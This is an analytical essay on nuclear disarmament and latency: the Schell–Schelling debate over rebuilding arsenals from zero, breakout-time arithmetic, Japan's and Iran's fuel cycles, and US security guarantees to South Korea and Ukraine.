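Russia's promise depends on American conduct, much as Khrushchev's did in 1960. Work at a test site may be a precaution or the start of a test series, and a rival can't easily tell which from photographs.

### Rebuilding from zero

Some writers have proposed readiness to build nuclear weapons as a substitute for the weapons themselves. Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, traces the idea to a 1946 American plan to put nuclear plants under international control. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others could seize theirs and build weapons too, and that prospect might deter the first. Jonathan Schell made the best-known case for the idea in *The Abolition* (1984).

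Schell started from the fact that nobody can unlearn how to make the bomb. *The Abolition* (McFarlane, 1984), a review of Schell's book of the same title, explains his argument in terms of time. Taking warheads off missiles delays nuclear war by the time needed to put them back, and dismantling the warheads delays it by the time needed to rebuild them. The same interval can reassure a government that fears cheating, because it could restore its own arsenal in that time. Schell wanted countries to keep the agreement without a world police force, because each knew it would gain nothing from a breakdown. In other words, he thought disarmament could be an assurance game.

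According to a reader's letter in The New York Review of Books, he hoped technical experts could confirm that a disarmed country could rearm in about a month. Lord Zuckerman, formerly the British government's chief scientific adviser on defence, replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of everything.

The economist Thomas Schelling objected to abolition partly because he thought rebuilding could be much quicker than Zuckerman believed. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) does not mention Schell but attacks the same idea, which he had been writing about since 1962. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. India, having already made some, might need a few weeks or less if it kept people and materials ready. A responsible government would make sure it had fissile material in a crisis and would have to assume that others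 had done the same. He wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

Schelling therefore expected a disarmed world to contain a dozen or so countries with hair-trigger plans to rebuild nuclear weapons, each with a list of the others' facilities to destroy. In a serious crisis they would all start building. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' laboratories, or threaten to unless they stopped work and let its inspectors in. He allowed that former nuclear powers might deter each other by making clear that they would answer any rearmament at once. But he doubted that this deterrence would survive the outbreak of a major war, when each government would expect the others to rebuild despite their promises.

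In The Nation's *Reaching Zero* (2010), Schell still held that the knowledge that lets a cheater build a bomb also lets everyone else respond in kind. But he no longer wanted elaborate plans for rearming, since he thought the threatened countries' conventional forces would surely be enough. Sagan argues in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (2009) that major powers that had given up their nuclear weapons would take a violation more seriously than they do today, because they could not rely on their arsenals to deter the violator. He regards the ability to rearm as both a danger and a source of stability, and wants monitoring good enough that no state could start rearming unnoticed.

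### How long the cheater is alone

Simple arithmetic helps show when each of them is right. Suppose a cheater needs *b* days to build its first weapons, and the other side notices after *d* days and then needs *r* days to build its own. The cheater is the only nuclear power for *d* + *r* − *b* days. The other side has *b* − *d* days to protest, impose sanctions or send in conventional forces before the first weapon exists.

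| Cheater needs | Other side needs | Notices after | Warning | Cheater alone for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 60 days | 20 days | 40 days | 20 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 20 days | 40 days | 50 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 20 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 5 days | 55 days | 5 days |

When both sides need the same time, the cheater's lead is simply the delay in noticing. Faster rebuilding on both sides does nothing to shorten it and leaves less time for diplomacy, which counts against the one-month standard that Schell hoped for. He would have done better to ask for slow rebuilding, equal on both sides, and quick detection. (Negotiators with Iran later tried to lengthen the same interval, *b*, under the name of breakout time.)

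Unequal rebuilding times are dangerous even if nobody intends to cheat. A country that needs 90 days to rebuild when its rival needs 60 must start 30 days earlier to finish at the same time, so it has to decide while a crisis is still unclear. Ford makes this point in the Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons* and adds that the winner of such a race would be tempted to strike before its rival finished. Ford also expects countries to compete over how fast they can rebuild, so times that start out equal might not stay equal.

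Even if both sides can rearm equally fast and the inspectors are good, a cheater gets a head start of some days. Its value depends on whether the other side's facilities would survive an attack by a handful of weapons. If they would, the cheater has only a short lead before it faces a nuclear-armed enemy, and Schell is right that cheating gains little. If they would not, the lead may decide the outcome, and Schelling is right that each side will want to go first.

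The payoffs from the earlier example give the same result. There, a hedge that let a party cheat faster raised T from 8 to 9 and the trust threshold to 3/4. If both sides hold the hedge, each can also respond sooner to the other's cheating, which lowers T. If a fast response lowers T by 1, T returns to 8 and the threshold falls to 1/2. If it lowers T by 2, the threshold falls to 3/8. But if the cheater can destroy the other side's facilities first, T stays at 9, and the lone restrainer may also lose the 3 that the hedge had added to S. The threshold would then be above 3/4.

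This also helps to explain why readiness did little harm under the test bans. The first country to resume testing gained data that it would need years to turn into deployed weapons, and its rival still had thousands of warheads. In a disarmed world, the first few bombs might be decisive within days. Any capacity to restart, including a reserve of computing power, is safer to hold when a rival has time to respond.

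Detection conflicts with survival, because inspectors need to know where the facilities are, while a country that expects an attack wants to hide them from its enemy. Schelling noticed this problem in proposals to store warheads away from their missiles under international supervision, since inspection would reveal the storage sites. A country could instead keep more known sites than a few weapons could destroy. Ford thinks the need to survive would lead governments to duplicate facilities in this way, but the United States has closed and merged weapons plants since the Cold War. Missile defences, which Schell included in his plan, have a similar drawback. They would give the victims of a breach more time to rearm, but they would also protect a cheater that had them.

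A standby capacity can also decay. Ford cites the difficulties the American weapons complex had in relearning, after a break, how to make plutonium cores and a special material for the W-76 warhead. The United States still had thousands of warheads at the time, and a budget to maintain them. With no warheads left, that budget would be harder to defend every year, and Ford suspects that dictatorships would find it easier than democracies to keep paying. If so, democracies would gradually come to need more time than dictatorships to rebuild, and might not find out how much more until they tried.

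## Nuclear latency in Japan and Iran

Japan and Iran have no nuclear arsenals to rebuild, but both built plants that can make the material for a nuclear weapon and said the plants were for energy. Japan has kept its plants for decades, with American consent. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's in June 2025, and Iranian nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began in February 2026.

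### Capacity and motive

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for its core. A country can separate plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing) or raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in natural uranium (enrichment). Both processes can also be used to make fuel for power stations. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) counts a country as latent if it can do either and has not built a weapon. Fuhrmann and his colleagues identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced an earlier dataset, which covers 1939 to 2012 and contains 31 latent countries, 10 of which later built weapons.

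Unlike latency, which is a capacity, hedging is a policy. The usual definition, from Ariel Levite in 2002, is keeping, or seeming to keep, a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons within a few weeks to a few years. The political scientist Vipin Narang later divided hedgers by how far they had gone towards a weapon. A technical hedger has the necessary capabilities, often from a civilian programme, but has made no plan to use them for a weapon. An insurance hedger deliberately shortens the time it would need to build a bomb in case a particular danger arises, such as the loss of an ally. A hard hedger does nearly everything needed to build a bomb and puts off only the final decision.

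Nuclear capacity that is a by-product of energy policy shortens breakout time just as much as capacity kept as insurance. A country's other actions are better evidence of its motive, for instance whether it works on warheads or keeps paying for a plant that no longer makes sense for energy.

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of Fuhrmann's book, describes several ways latent capacity can protect its owner. The owner can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, threaten to build one and use it later in the same war, or leave an enemy unsure whether the owner already has one. A Yugoslav general made the first kind of threat in 1977, when he said that whether his country made atomic weapons depended least of all on Yugoslavia.

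A threat to build a bomb works only if the rival believes the country won't build one when left alone. Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that countries bargaining with Washington therefore do best with a middle level of capacity, enough to make the threat believable but not so much that Washington doubts they will stop short of a bomb. New Books Network's *Leveraging Latency*, a summary of his later book, places the best point around the ability to produce fissile material. Both Iran and Japan went well past that point.

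### Japan's fuel cycle

Japan's main plants for reprocessing used nuclear fuel and enriching uranium are at Rokkasho, a village in the north of the main island. The reprocessing plant has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, enough to yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium. Construction began in 1993, but the plant has still not opened for commercial use. nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) describes repeated postponements and a fuel policy with no clear way forward. An older, smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai has closed, and British and French plants separated most of the plutonium that Japan owns.

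At the end of 2025 Japan had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, 9.9 tonnes in Japan and 34.5 tonnes abroad. These figures come from an August 2026 report by Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, cited by a Chinese arms control official in 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*. The stock in Japan had grown by 1.3 tonnes in a year. The official said the total was theoretically enough for several thousand warheads. That is about right, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. By that measure, the plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for more than 1,200 bombs. Plutonium from power reactors is harder to work with than weapons-grade plutonium, but it can be used in bombs.

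Estimates of how soon Japan could have a nuclear weapon vary widely. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said it would take less than a year, and *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* mentions other estimates of two years and of under six months. In 2006 a Japanese newspaper reported an internal government study that estimated a prototype warhead would take three to five years. The longer estimate may be more realistic for a reliable weapon, because Japan has plenty of plutonium but no known experience of designing or testing warheads.

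Japanese officials have more than once studied whether to build a nuclear bomb and advised against it. A secret study for the prime minister's office in 1968–70 found that Japan could make one, but that doing so would alarm its neighbours and isolate it diplomatically, and that the country would still be too small and crowded to survive a nuclear exchange. The Defense Agency reached a similar conclusion in 1995, partly because a Japanese bomb would damage the alliance with the United States.

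Yet some officials wanted to keep the option. A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that Japan stay non-nuclear for the time being but always keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann quotes one former defence minister who credited the country's latency with "very great defensive deterrent functions" and another who called it a tacit nuclear deterrent. An unnamed defence official told an interviewer he thought Japan would begin building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil, even without a nuclear warhead.

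Japan's fuel cycle also looks suspicious on economic grounds. The reactor Japan built to run on plutonium failed, and by mid-2026 the country had restarted only 15 of the 54 reactors it had before the Fukushima accident of 2011, according to Antena 3's *Japonia a repornit cea mai mare centrală nucleară din lume*. Japan says that recycling fuel helps a country with few resources and reduces the volume and toxicity of its waste, but a government that keeps separating plutonium with so few reactors to burn it in might well have another use in mind.

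Limited storage for used fuel may also explain why Japan has not cancelled the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. Cooling pools at Japanese power stations are nearly 80 percent full, and reactors will have to stop if the used fuel has nowhere to go. The prefecture around Rokkasho agreed to take the fuel on the understanding that it would be reprocessed, and if the project collapses, an agreement lets the prefecture send it back. Cancelling the plant could therefore shut down reactors elsewhere in Japan.

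Japan's plutonium stock also does not look like a deliberate weapons reserve. More than three-quarters of it is in Europe, where Japan could hardly collect it in a crisis. A government that urgently wanted insurance would probably not have let its main plant run almost thirty years late. Japan also promised in 2018 to reduce the stock, although it has fallen only slightly since then. Most likely, Japan built the fuel cycle because of energy policy and local politics, and some officials were glad of the insurance it provided. In Narang's terms, that puts Japan somewhere between a technical hedger and an insurance hedger.

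The political limits on using this capacity have weakened. Since 1967 Japanese governments have followed three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Kommersant's *Япония позволила себе табуированную лексику* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said it was time to end the unspoken ban on discussing whether to keep these principles. In November the ruling party said it would revise the country's three main security documents by the end of the year. Rahman (2026), in *Japan to revise national security policy, weaken postwar non-nuclear commitments*, also describes a dispute over nuclear-powered submarines, in which opponents had collected 47,000 signatures. Such submarines would not carry nuclear weapons, but international rules let a country withdraw naval reactor fuel from normal inspection.

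### How the 2015 deal produced one year

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Unlike the estimates for Japan, this measure excludes the time needed to build the weapon, which would have taken Iran months more.

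Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f),

where p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each, and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)].

Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it reaches 3.67 percent, the level for power stations, because the plant has by then discarded nearly nine-tenths of the material it started with. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, the amount in about 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste retains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Starting from 3.67 percent takes only about 1,460 if the waste is left at the natural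 level.

Before the deal, Iran was running roughly 10,000 first-generation centrifuges and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, far more than it needed to start on a bomb. The deal let it enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, using 5,060 of these centrifuges, and keep 300 kilograms of the enriched gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. That stock would yield only about 6.7 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Iran would have to make the other 21 kilograms needed for a bomb from natural uranium, and the total enrichment would take about 4,420 separative work units. The times below assume that each centrifuge does 0.9 units a year.

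| Centrifuges running | Stock at 3.67 percent | Work for one bomb | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Ample | 1,460 units | 2 months |
| 5,060 | Ample | 1,460 units | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 203 kg | 4,420 units | 6 months |
| 5,060 | 203 kg | 4,420 units | 12 months |

American officials gave about the same figures at the time, two to three months before the deal and a year under it. Neither the cut in machines nor the cut in the stock would have been enough by itself. The two sides could also have traded one for the other. If Iran had given up its entire stock, it could have run about 1,000 more centrifuges and still needed a year. (The calculation ignores the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges, and a skilled designer might need less uranium, so the result is less precise than it looks.)

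The enrichment limit mattered because a stock of more highly enriched uranium would have made the other limits nearly useless. With the same 5,060 centrifuges, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about three weeks from 147 kilograms enriched to 20 percent, or in a week from 43 kilograms enriched to 60 percent.

All this applies only to plants that inspectors know about. To make a secret plant harder to supply, the deal let inspectors monitor Iran's production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and its uranium ore for 25. The limits on enrichment would end sooner. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time would fall almost to zero after about 13 years, as Iran installed better centrifuges.

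The Iran nuclear deal lengthened the time Iran would need to rebuild its capacity if it cheated and shortened the time others would need to notice, so the other side would have more warning. Iran also kept a working enrichment industry as a hedge, so it could immediately enrich more if the United States broke its side of the deal.

### Breakout time since 2018

The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. It was enriching uranium to 20 percent by January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time, the time it needs to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days.

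Iran took these steps gradually and announced them, so it may have meant them as pressure to bring the Americans back. If so, they failed. By June 2025 the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said this could make as many as 10 bombs, but that Iran did not necessarily have a weapon. The formula also gives 10 bombs.

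Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined it. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to inspectors, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. But on 12 June Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the bombing stopped inspectors from visiting it the next day as planned. Diplomats think the plant is in a network of tunnels, according to Weiss (2026) in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, and satellites have photographed vehicles moving nearby.

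President Trump said the attacks had "obliterated" Iran's programme, but on 28 February 2026 he and Israel began a war with the same declared purpose of preventing an Iranian bomb. The heaviest fighting ended in April without an agreement on nuclear work. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, an IAEA report of 13 November listed 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched uranium whose condition and location inspectors could not check. The amounts date from before the first bombing, and nobody outside Iran can say how much of the material is still usable.

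Breakout time in late 2026 is therefore unknown. The bombing probably lengthened it, but also removed the inspectors who could have measured it. If Iran can reach its 60 percent enriched uranium and has 200 working centrifuges of a newer type, each doing five separative work units a year, it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about five weeks, in a building no bigger than a supermarket. If the uranium is buried or spoiled and the centrifuges are destroyed, Iran might need a year or several years.

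Iran says inspections cannot restart while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw no further need for military action in November, because economic pressure was doing so much damage.

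### Does latency protect anyone?

Researchers disagree about whether countries with nuclear latency are safer. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach found that other states were less likely to start military disputes with latent countries, but called the evidence preliminary. Two years later, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark used a different research design, counted only violent disputes and found no such protection. They also found that latency did not help countries win concessions, and that latent countries were more likely to face American sanctions.

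Fuhrmann's later work suggests that the disagreement arises because latency has opposite effects depending on what its owner seems to want. He measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. He then compared pairs in which one state acquired enrichment or reprocessing capability with similar pairs in which neither did, before and after the acquisition. The rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more alike for at least six years when the newly latent state was not racing for a bomb, and 10 to 32 percent less alike when it was.

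Votes at the United Nations are only indirect evidence about war and peace, and a measure of how similarly two countries vote cannot show which one moved. A newly latent country might have moved towards its rival to calm it down, which would be a drawback of latency. But Fuhrmann also reports that restrained latent states had fewer international crises, and that their rivals were less inclined to build bombs of their own. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann, 2024) extends the analysis to fatal military disputes and American troop deployments. States that raced for a bomb deterred others less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop them from becoming stronger.

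It is hard to know how much of this is due to latency. Countries that expect an attack have more reason to seek the technology, which would hide any protection the technology gives. A country with calm neighbours also has less reason to race. Researchers must also judge whether a programme was restrained.

Mehta and Whitlark found that latency could also make a state more aggressive. Fuhrmann and Tkach had looked for the same effect and found no firm evidence of it. *When personalism matters* (2024) reports that latent states start more conflicts under personalist dictators, who face few checks at home, which could reconcile the two results. If that is right, the danger a latent rival poses depends as much on its government as on its nuclear capability.

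### Why one hedge survived

Breakout speed does not explain why Iran was attacked and Japan was not. Japan has had tonnes of separated plutonium for decades. Its enrichment plant at Rokkasho is designed for about 1.5 million separative work units a year, some 300 times what the 2015 deal allowed Iran, though it has run well below that capacity. Israel also destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 before either country was close to a bomb. Speed may help explain when Israel attacked Iran, although by then Israel had also badly weakened Iran's air defences and its allies in Lebanon.

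Inspection is a better but still incomplete explanation. Iran secretly built its plant at Natanz and another near Qom, which Washington knew about for three years before exposing it in 2009. In 2021 Iran stopped applying the wider inspection rules that Japan accepts, so the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Even so, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily until the bombing began. They knew how much uranium Iran had, and the size of that stock was much of what alarmed Iran's enemies.

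The two countries' intentions also differed. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, and uranium enriched to 60 percent has no plausible use in its power stations. Japan has no comparable record. But in March 2025 American intelligence judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that its leader had not authorised one. Israel and the United States attacked because of what Iran might decide later, and their view of that depended on how they regarded its government.

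Iran's history suggests that alliance ties matter more than any of the other three factors. In 1974 the Shah said that his country would have nuclear weapons "without any doubt, and sooner than one might think". The United States was helping Iran's nuclear programme at the time and continued until the 1979 revolution, although officials could see the long-term risk. Alliance ties also gave Japan less reason to build a bomb, because its protection came partly from the American promise to defend it.

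Alliance also has limits as an explanation. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted to warn it that the whole security relationship was at stake. An ally that Washington suspects of wanting a bomb can expect heavy pressure, but not a military attack. And Brazil has had enrichment plants for decades without an American guarantee like Japan's. It had no enemy that both feared a Brazilian attack and had the means to prevent one. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still considers Japan, Germany and the Netherlands particularly well placed to gain from latency, because all three can make fissile material and few people suspect them of building a bomb.

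The attacks on Iran fit poorly with one part of Fuhrmann's theory. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues that working enrichment plants make a preventive attack less attractive, because they tend to be numerous, scattered and well protected, and bombing them may spread radioactive material. Iran had at least five important known sites, one of them about 300 feet below a mountain. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former Iranian president, had expected Iran's neighbours to draw the proper conclusion once it mastered the fuel cycle. Fuhrmann acknowledged that a country as strong as the United States might destroy several scattered plants. He also predicted that knowledge would survive the bombing, and the missing uranium suggests that material may too.

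Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes attacks on nuclear facilities as relatively rare. He and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered them. Even a small risk of attack can change whether restraint is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a hedge that also helped a cheater left R at 9.5, S at 2.5, T at 9 and P at 4, for a trust threshold of 3/4. Suppose a preventive attack lowers its victim's payoff by 10.

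| Chance of attack if restraining | Chance of attack if racing | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 0.45 |
| 4% | 4% | 0.75 |
| 4% | 0% | 0.95 |

The threat of attack encourages restraint only if racing is more dangerous than restraint. The last row is possible when a country that restrains declares its plants and lets inspectors in, while one that races hides everything. Iran now claims that the United States and Israel used inspection as legal cover for their attacks. Whether or not that claim is fair, a government that believes the claim has a reason to keep its next plant secret.

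## Security guarantees to South Korea and Ukraine

A country can also do without nuclear weapons by relying on someone else's. The United States has promised to help defend more than thirty countries. South Korea has had such a promise since 1953 but still started a nuclear weapons programme. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union in return for much weaker assurances, and Russia has since invaded it twice.

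### What a promise of help is worth

A security guarantee raises S, the payoff of a party that restrains while its rival races. For a country under threat, the rival races by attacking or by arming itself to attack. If the protector's help is worth H and comes with probability q, S rises by q × H. In the standard example, where R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, help worth 4 would cancel the whole exposure, P − S, if it came.

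| Chance that help comes | Expected help | Exposure | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 1 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 0.67 |

The threshold rises most when an ally first begins to doubt its protector. It rises by 33 points when the chance of help falls from 100 to 75 percent, but by only 7 points when the chance falls from 25 percent to zero. A protector that its ally trusts completely can therefore do a lot of harm with a change it regards as minor.

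Allies have good reasons to doubt a protector's promise to defend them. No court can make the protector fight, and fighting may become more dangerous after the promise is made. In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland, so defending Seoul might now lead to the destruction of an American city. Lanoszka (2018) argues in *Atomic Assurance* that written commitments are often too vague to settle such doubts, and that allies judge a promise largely by the troops the protector keeps on their soil. Those troops can fight from the first day, and their deaths would make it hard for their government to stay out of the war.

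The protector has the opposite worry, which scholars call entrapment. An ally that is sure of help may start quarrels it would otherwise avoid and drag its protector into a war. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, at his residence, the Blue House. Park wanted the United States to promise to join in immediate retaliation after any similar raid, but President Johnson's envoy, Cyrus Vance, refused. Such a promise would have raised S for South Korea, but it might also have raised T, because Park could have hit the North harder with American forces behind him. A vague promise limits this moral hazard but leaves the ally less sure of help.

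### Park's weapons programme

At the end of the 1960s the United States had about 61,000 troops in South Korea. President Nixon wanted Asian allies to do more for their own defence. When they met in August 1969, South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, asked Nixon about troop withdrawals and got no direct answer. Within months Nixon told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that it was time to cut the force by half. South Korea had sent more than two divisions to fight in Vietnam, and its leaders seem to have believed that this would keep the American divisions in Korea.

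In 1970 the United States announced that one of its two divisions in South Korea would leave by June 1971, reducing the force to about 40,000. Park called the news a "profound shock". In August Vice President Spiro Agnew told a press conference in Seoul that all the troops would be gone within five years.

South Korea set up two defence agencies that same month and tasked them with working out whether to build nuclear weapons. The weapons programme, Project 890, began in earnest in 1972. By 1974 South Korea had signed contracts with a French company to design a reprocessing plant and with a Belgian one for fuel facilities, and had arranged to import a type of Canadian reactor that could make weapons-grade plutonium. But the programme was still mostly an aspiration.

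Lanoszka concedes that direct evidence linking the troop withdrawal to the programme is lacking. The timing fits, but Nixon's pursuit of better relations with China also alarmed Seoul, and North Korea had become more aggressive. However, North Korea's 1968 raid had not led Park to start a weapons programme, and the American nuclear weapons in South Korea stayed when the troops left. The troop withdrawal is therefore the most likely trigger.

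### How the United States stopped it

American officials discovered the programme in late 1974, a few months after India had exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. President Ford's administration put pressure on South Korea through its energy supply. The country imported more than half its energy and hoped that nuclear power would help, but its reactors depended on American loans and uranium. The administration threatened to stop the US Export-Import Bank from financing a second reactor at Kori. It also pressed the foreign suppliers. France withdrew its help with reprocessing, and the Belgian company ended its contract in 1977. South Korea had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons.

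Ford also gave Park much of what Nixon had refused him. Ford told Park in November 1974 that the American troops would stay, and his officials later offered South Korea advanced weapons. When the Pentagon proposed further changes to the American force, Kissinger advised against even planning for them.

It is unclear whether anyone threatened to end the alliance itself. Several accounts report that someone did, but they rely on interviews from long afterwards. A note by the British ambassador in Seoul is probably better evidence. Richard Sneider, the American ambassador, told him of orders to warn Park that the United States would cut off all economic aid and withdraw its nuclear weapons if South Korea went ahead. Lanoszka finds both threats credible, but not a threat to end the alliance, because ending it would have unsettled the rest of East Asia.

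The next president, Jimmy Carter, nearly undid the settlement. He had campaigned on bringing the troops home, and in May 1977 he ordered all American ground forces to leave by 1982. According to one historian, Park had told an adviser in the month of Carter's election to build up the nuclear industry "without making much noise". Park's foreign minister later said publicly that South Korea could make its own judgment if its security required it. Carter wanted to warn Park that any move towards nuclear weapons would end the security relationship, but Park already expected to lose the troops, so this was a weak threat. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal. In the early 1980s, South Korean scientists were still breaking inspection rules with experiments in plutonium separation and enrichment.

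An ally and its protector can see the same promise differently. In mid-1977, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington extend to South Korea the nuclear umbrella that Japan had. This baffled the ambassador, since South Korea already had an alliance treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. But South Korea's choice depended on how likely South Koreans thought American help was, and some of them evidently did not know that they had been promised it.

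### Threatening to leave a frightened ally

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany from 1954 to 1969, Gerzhoy argues that a protector may have to threaten a client with abandonment to keep it from building the bomb. Miller (2016) explains the reasoning in *Article Review 50*, a review of the study. A client in danger can't be certain that its protector will always be there, so it wants both a guarantee and a bomb. The protector must threaten to leave if the client builds one and promise to stay if it doesn't. The threat works only if the client depends heavily on the protector's forces.

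West Germany hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and had physical access to American nuclear weapons, but its leaders still wanted their own. This counts against the claim in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) that a country seeks nuclear weapons only if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers. Miller points out that the United States plainly did cover the Soviet threat to West Germany.

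Lanoszka raises an obvious difficulty for Gerzhoy's argument. If fear of abandonment makes an ally want the bomb, a threat of abandonment should make it want the bomb more. Whether it does depends on whether the ally can avoid abandonment by holding back. Suppose help is worth 4 and has a 75 percent chance of coming, so its expected value is 3. A promise to help the ally even if it builds a bomb leaves its exposure unchanged, because the promise applies whether or not it holds back. A threat to leave if the ally builds a bomb keeps the 3 out of P. R stays at 10 in every row.

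| Protector's policy | S | T | P | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the ally whatever it builds | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2/3 |
| Helps only if the ally restrains | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Gives no help, but imposes a penalty of 2 for building | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Helps only if the ally restrains, and imposes the penalty | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row S exceeds P, so restraint is the ally's better choice whatever its rival does. The threat Gerzhoy describes therefore matters, because it makes the guarantee a reason for restraint. Carter's threat could have little effect, because he was already planning to remove much of the protection he threatened to withdraw.

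The economic penalty in the third row has the same effect even if the ally does not believe any promise of help. This may explain why the pressure over South Korea's reactors worked so soon after the fall of Saigon, when American promises in Asia were less credible than usual. Lanoszka considers economic and technological leverage the best tool a protector has, and South Korea's history supports him, but such leverage is of little use against an ally that can finance and fuel its own reactors.

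In practice, a threat to leave may also make the ally doubt that the protector would have stayed in any case. A 2023–24 survey of 110 foreign-policy officials and experts in sixteen European NATO countries gives some idea of the size of this effect. Respondents' average support for a national nuclear weapon was 1.9 on a scale of 1 to 5. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined the United States abandoning their country or withdrawing its troops unconditionally, and to 2.18 when they imagined it threatening to abandon them unless they spent more on defence. The conditional threat therefore raised support by about 60 percent as much as unconditional abandonment or withdrawal did. The survey did not include a threat tied to nuclear weapons, which would also have given respondents a reason not to build them.

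Miller asks why clients start weapons programmes if they can expect such pressure. They may hope to keep the programme secret, or to trade it for more protection. *Securing guarantees*, by Phillips, argues that building towards a bomb can strengthen a great power's commitment, and Park did get firmer promises after the United States caught him. An ally that sees this happen learns that cheating may win it more protection. Miller's research suggests that Washington had no reputation for punishing such programmes until the 1970s, so early clients may have expected to go unpunished.

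### What the statistics can show

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea, and concludes that security guarantees make countries significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons. *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (Reiter, 2014) tests three kinds of commitment separately. It finds strong evidence that foreign nuclear weapons on a country's soil reduce its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do.

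Reiter's results are almost the reverse of what happened in South Korea, where the nuclear weapons stayed, some of the troops left, and the government began a nuclear weapons programme. Reiter and Lanoszka could both be right, because Lanoszka's claim is about sudden withdrawals, which a comparison of countries with and without foreign troops would miss. South Korea would count as having troops both before and after 1971, because 40,000 Americans remained.

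The evidence also depends on which outcome is measured. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, find that an alliance with a nuclear power prevents armed conflict better than nuclear weapons stationed locally. Reiter asked a different question, whether the protected country wants a bomb, so the findings don't contradict each other. An attacker may take an alliance seriously even when the protected country doubts it.

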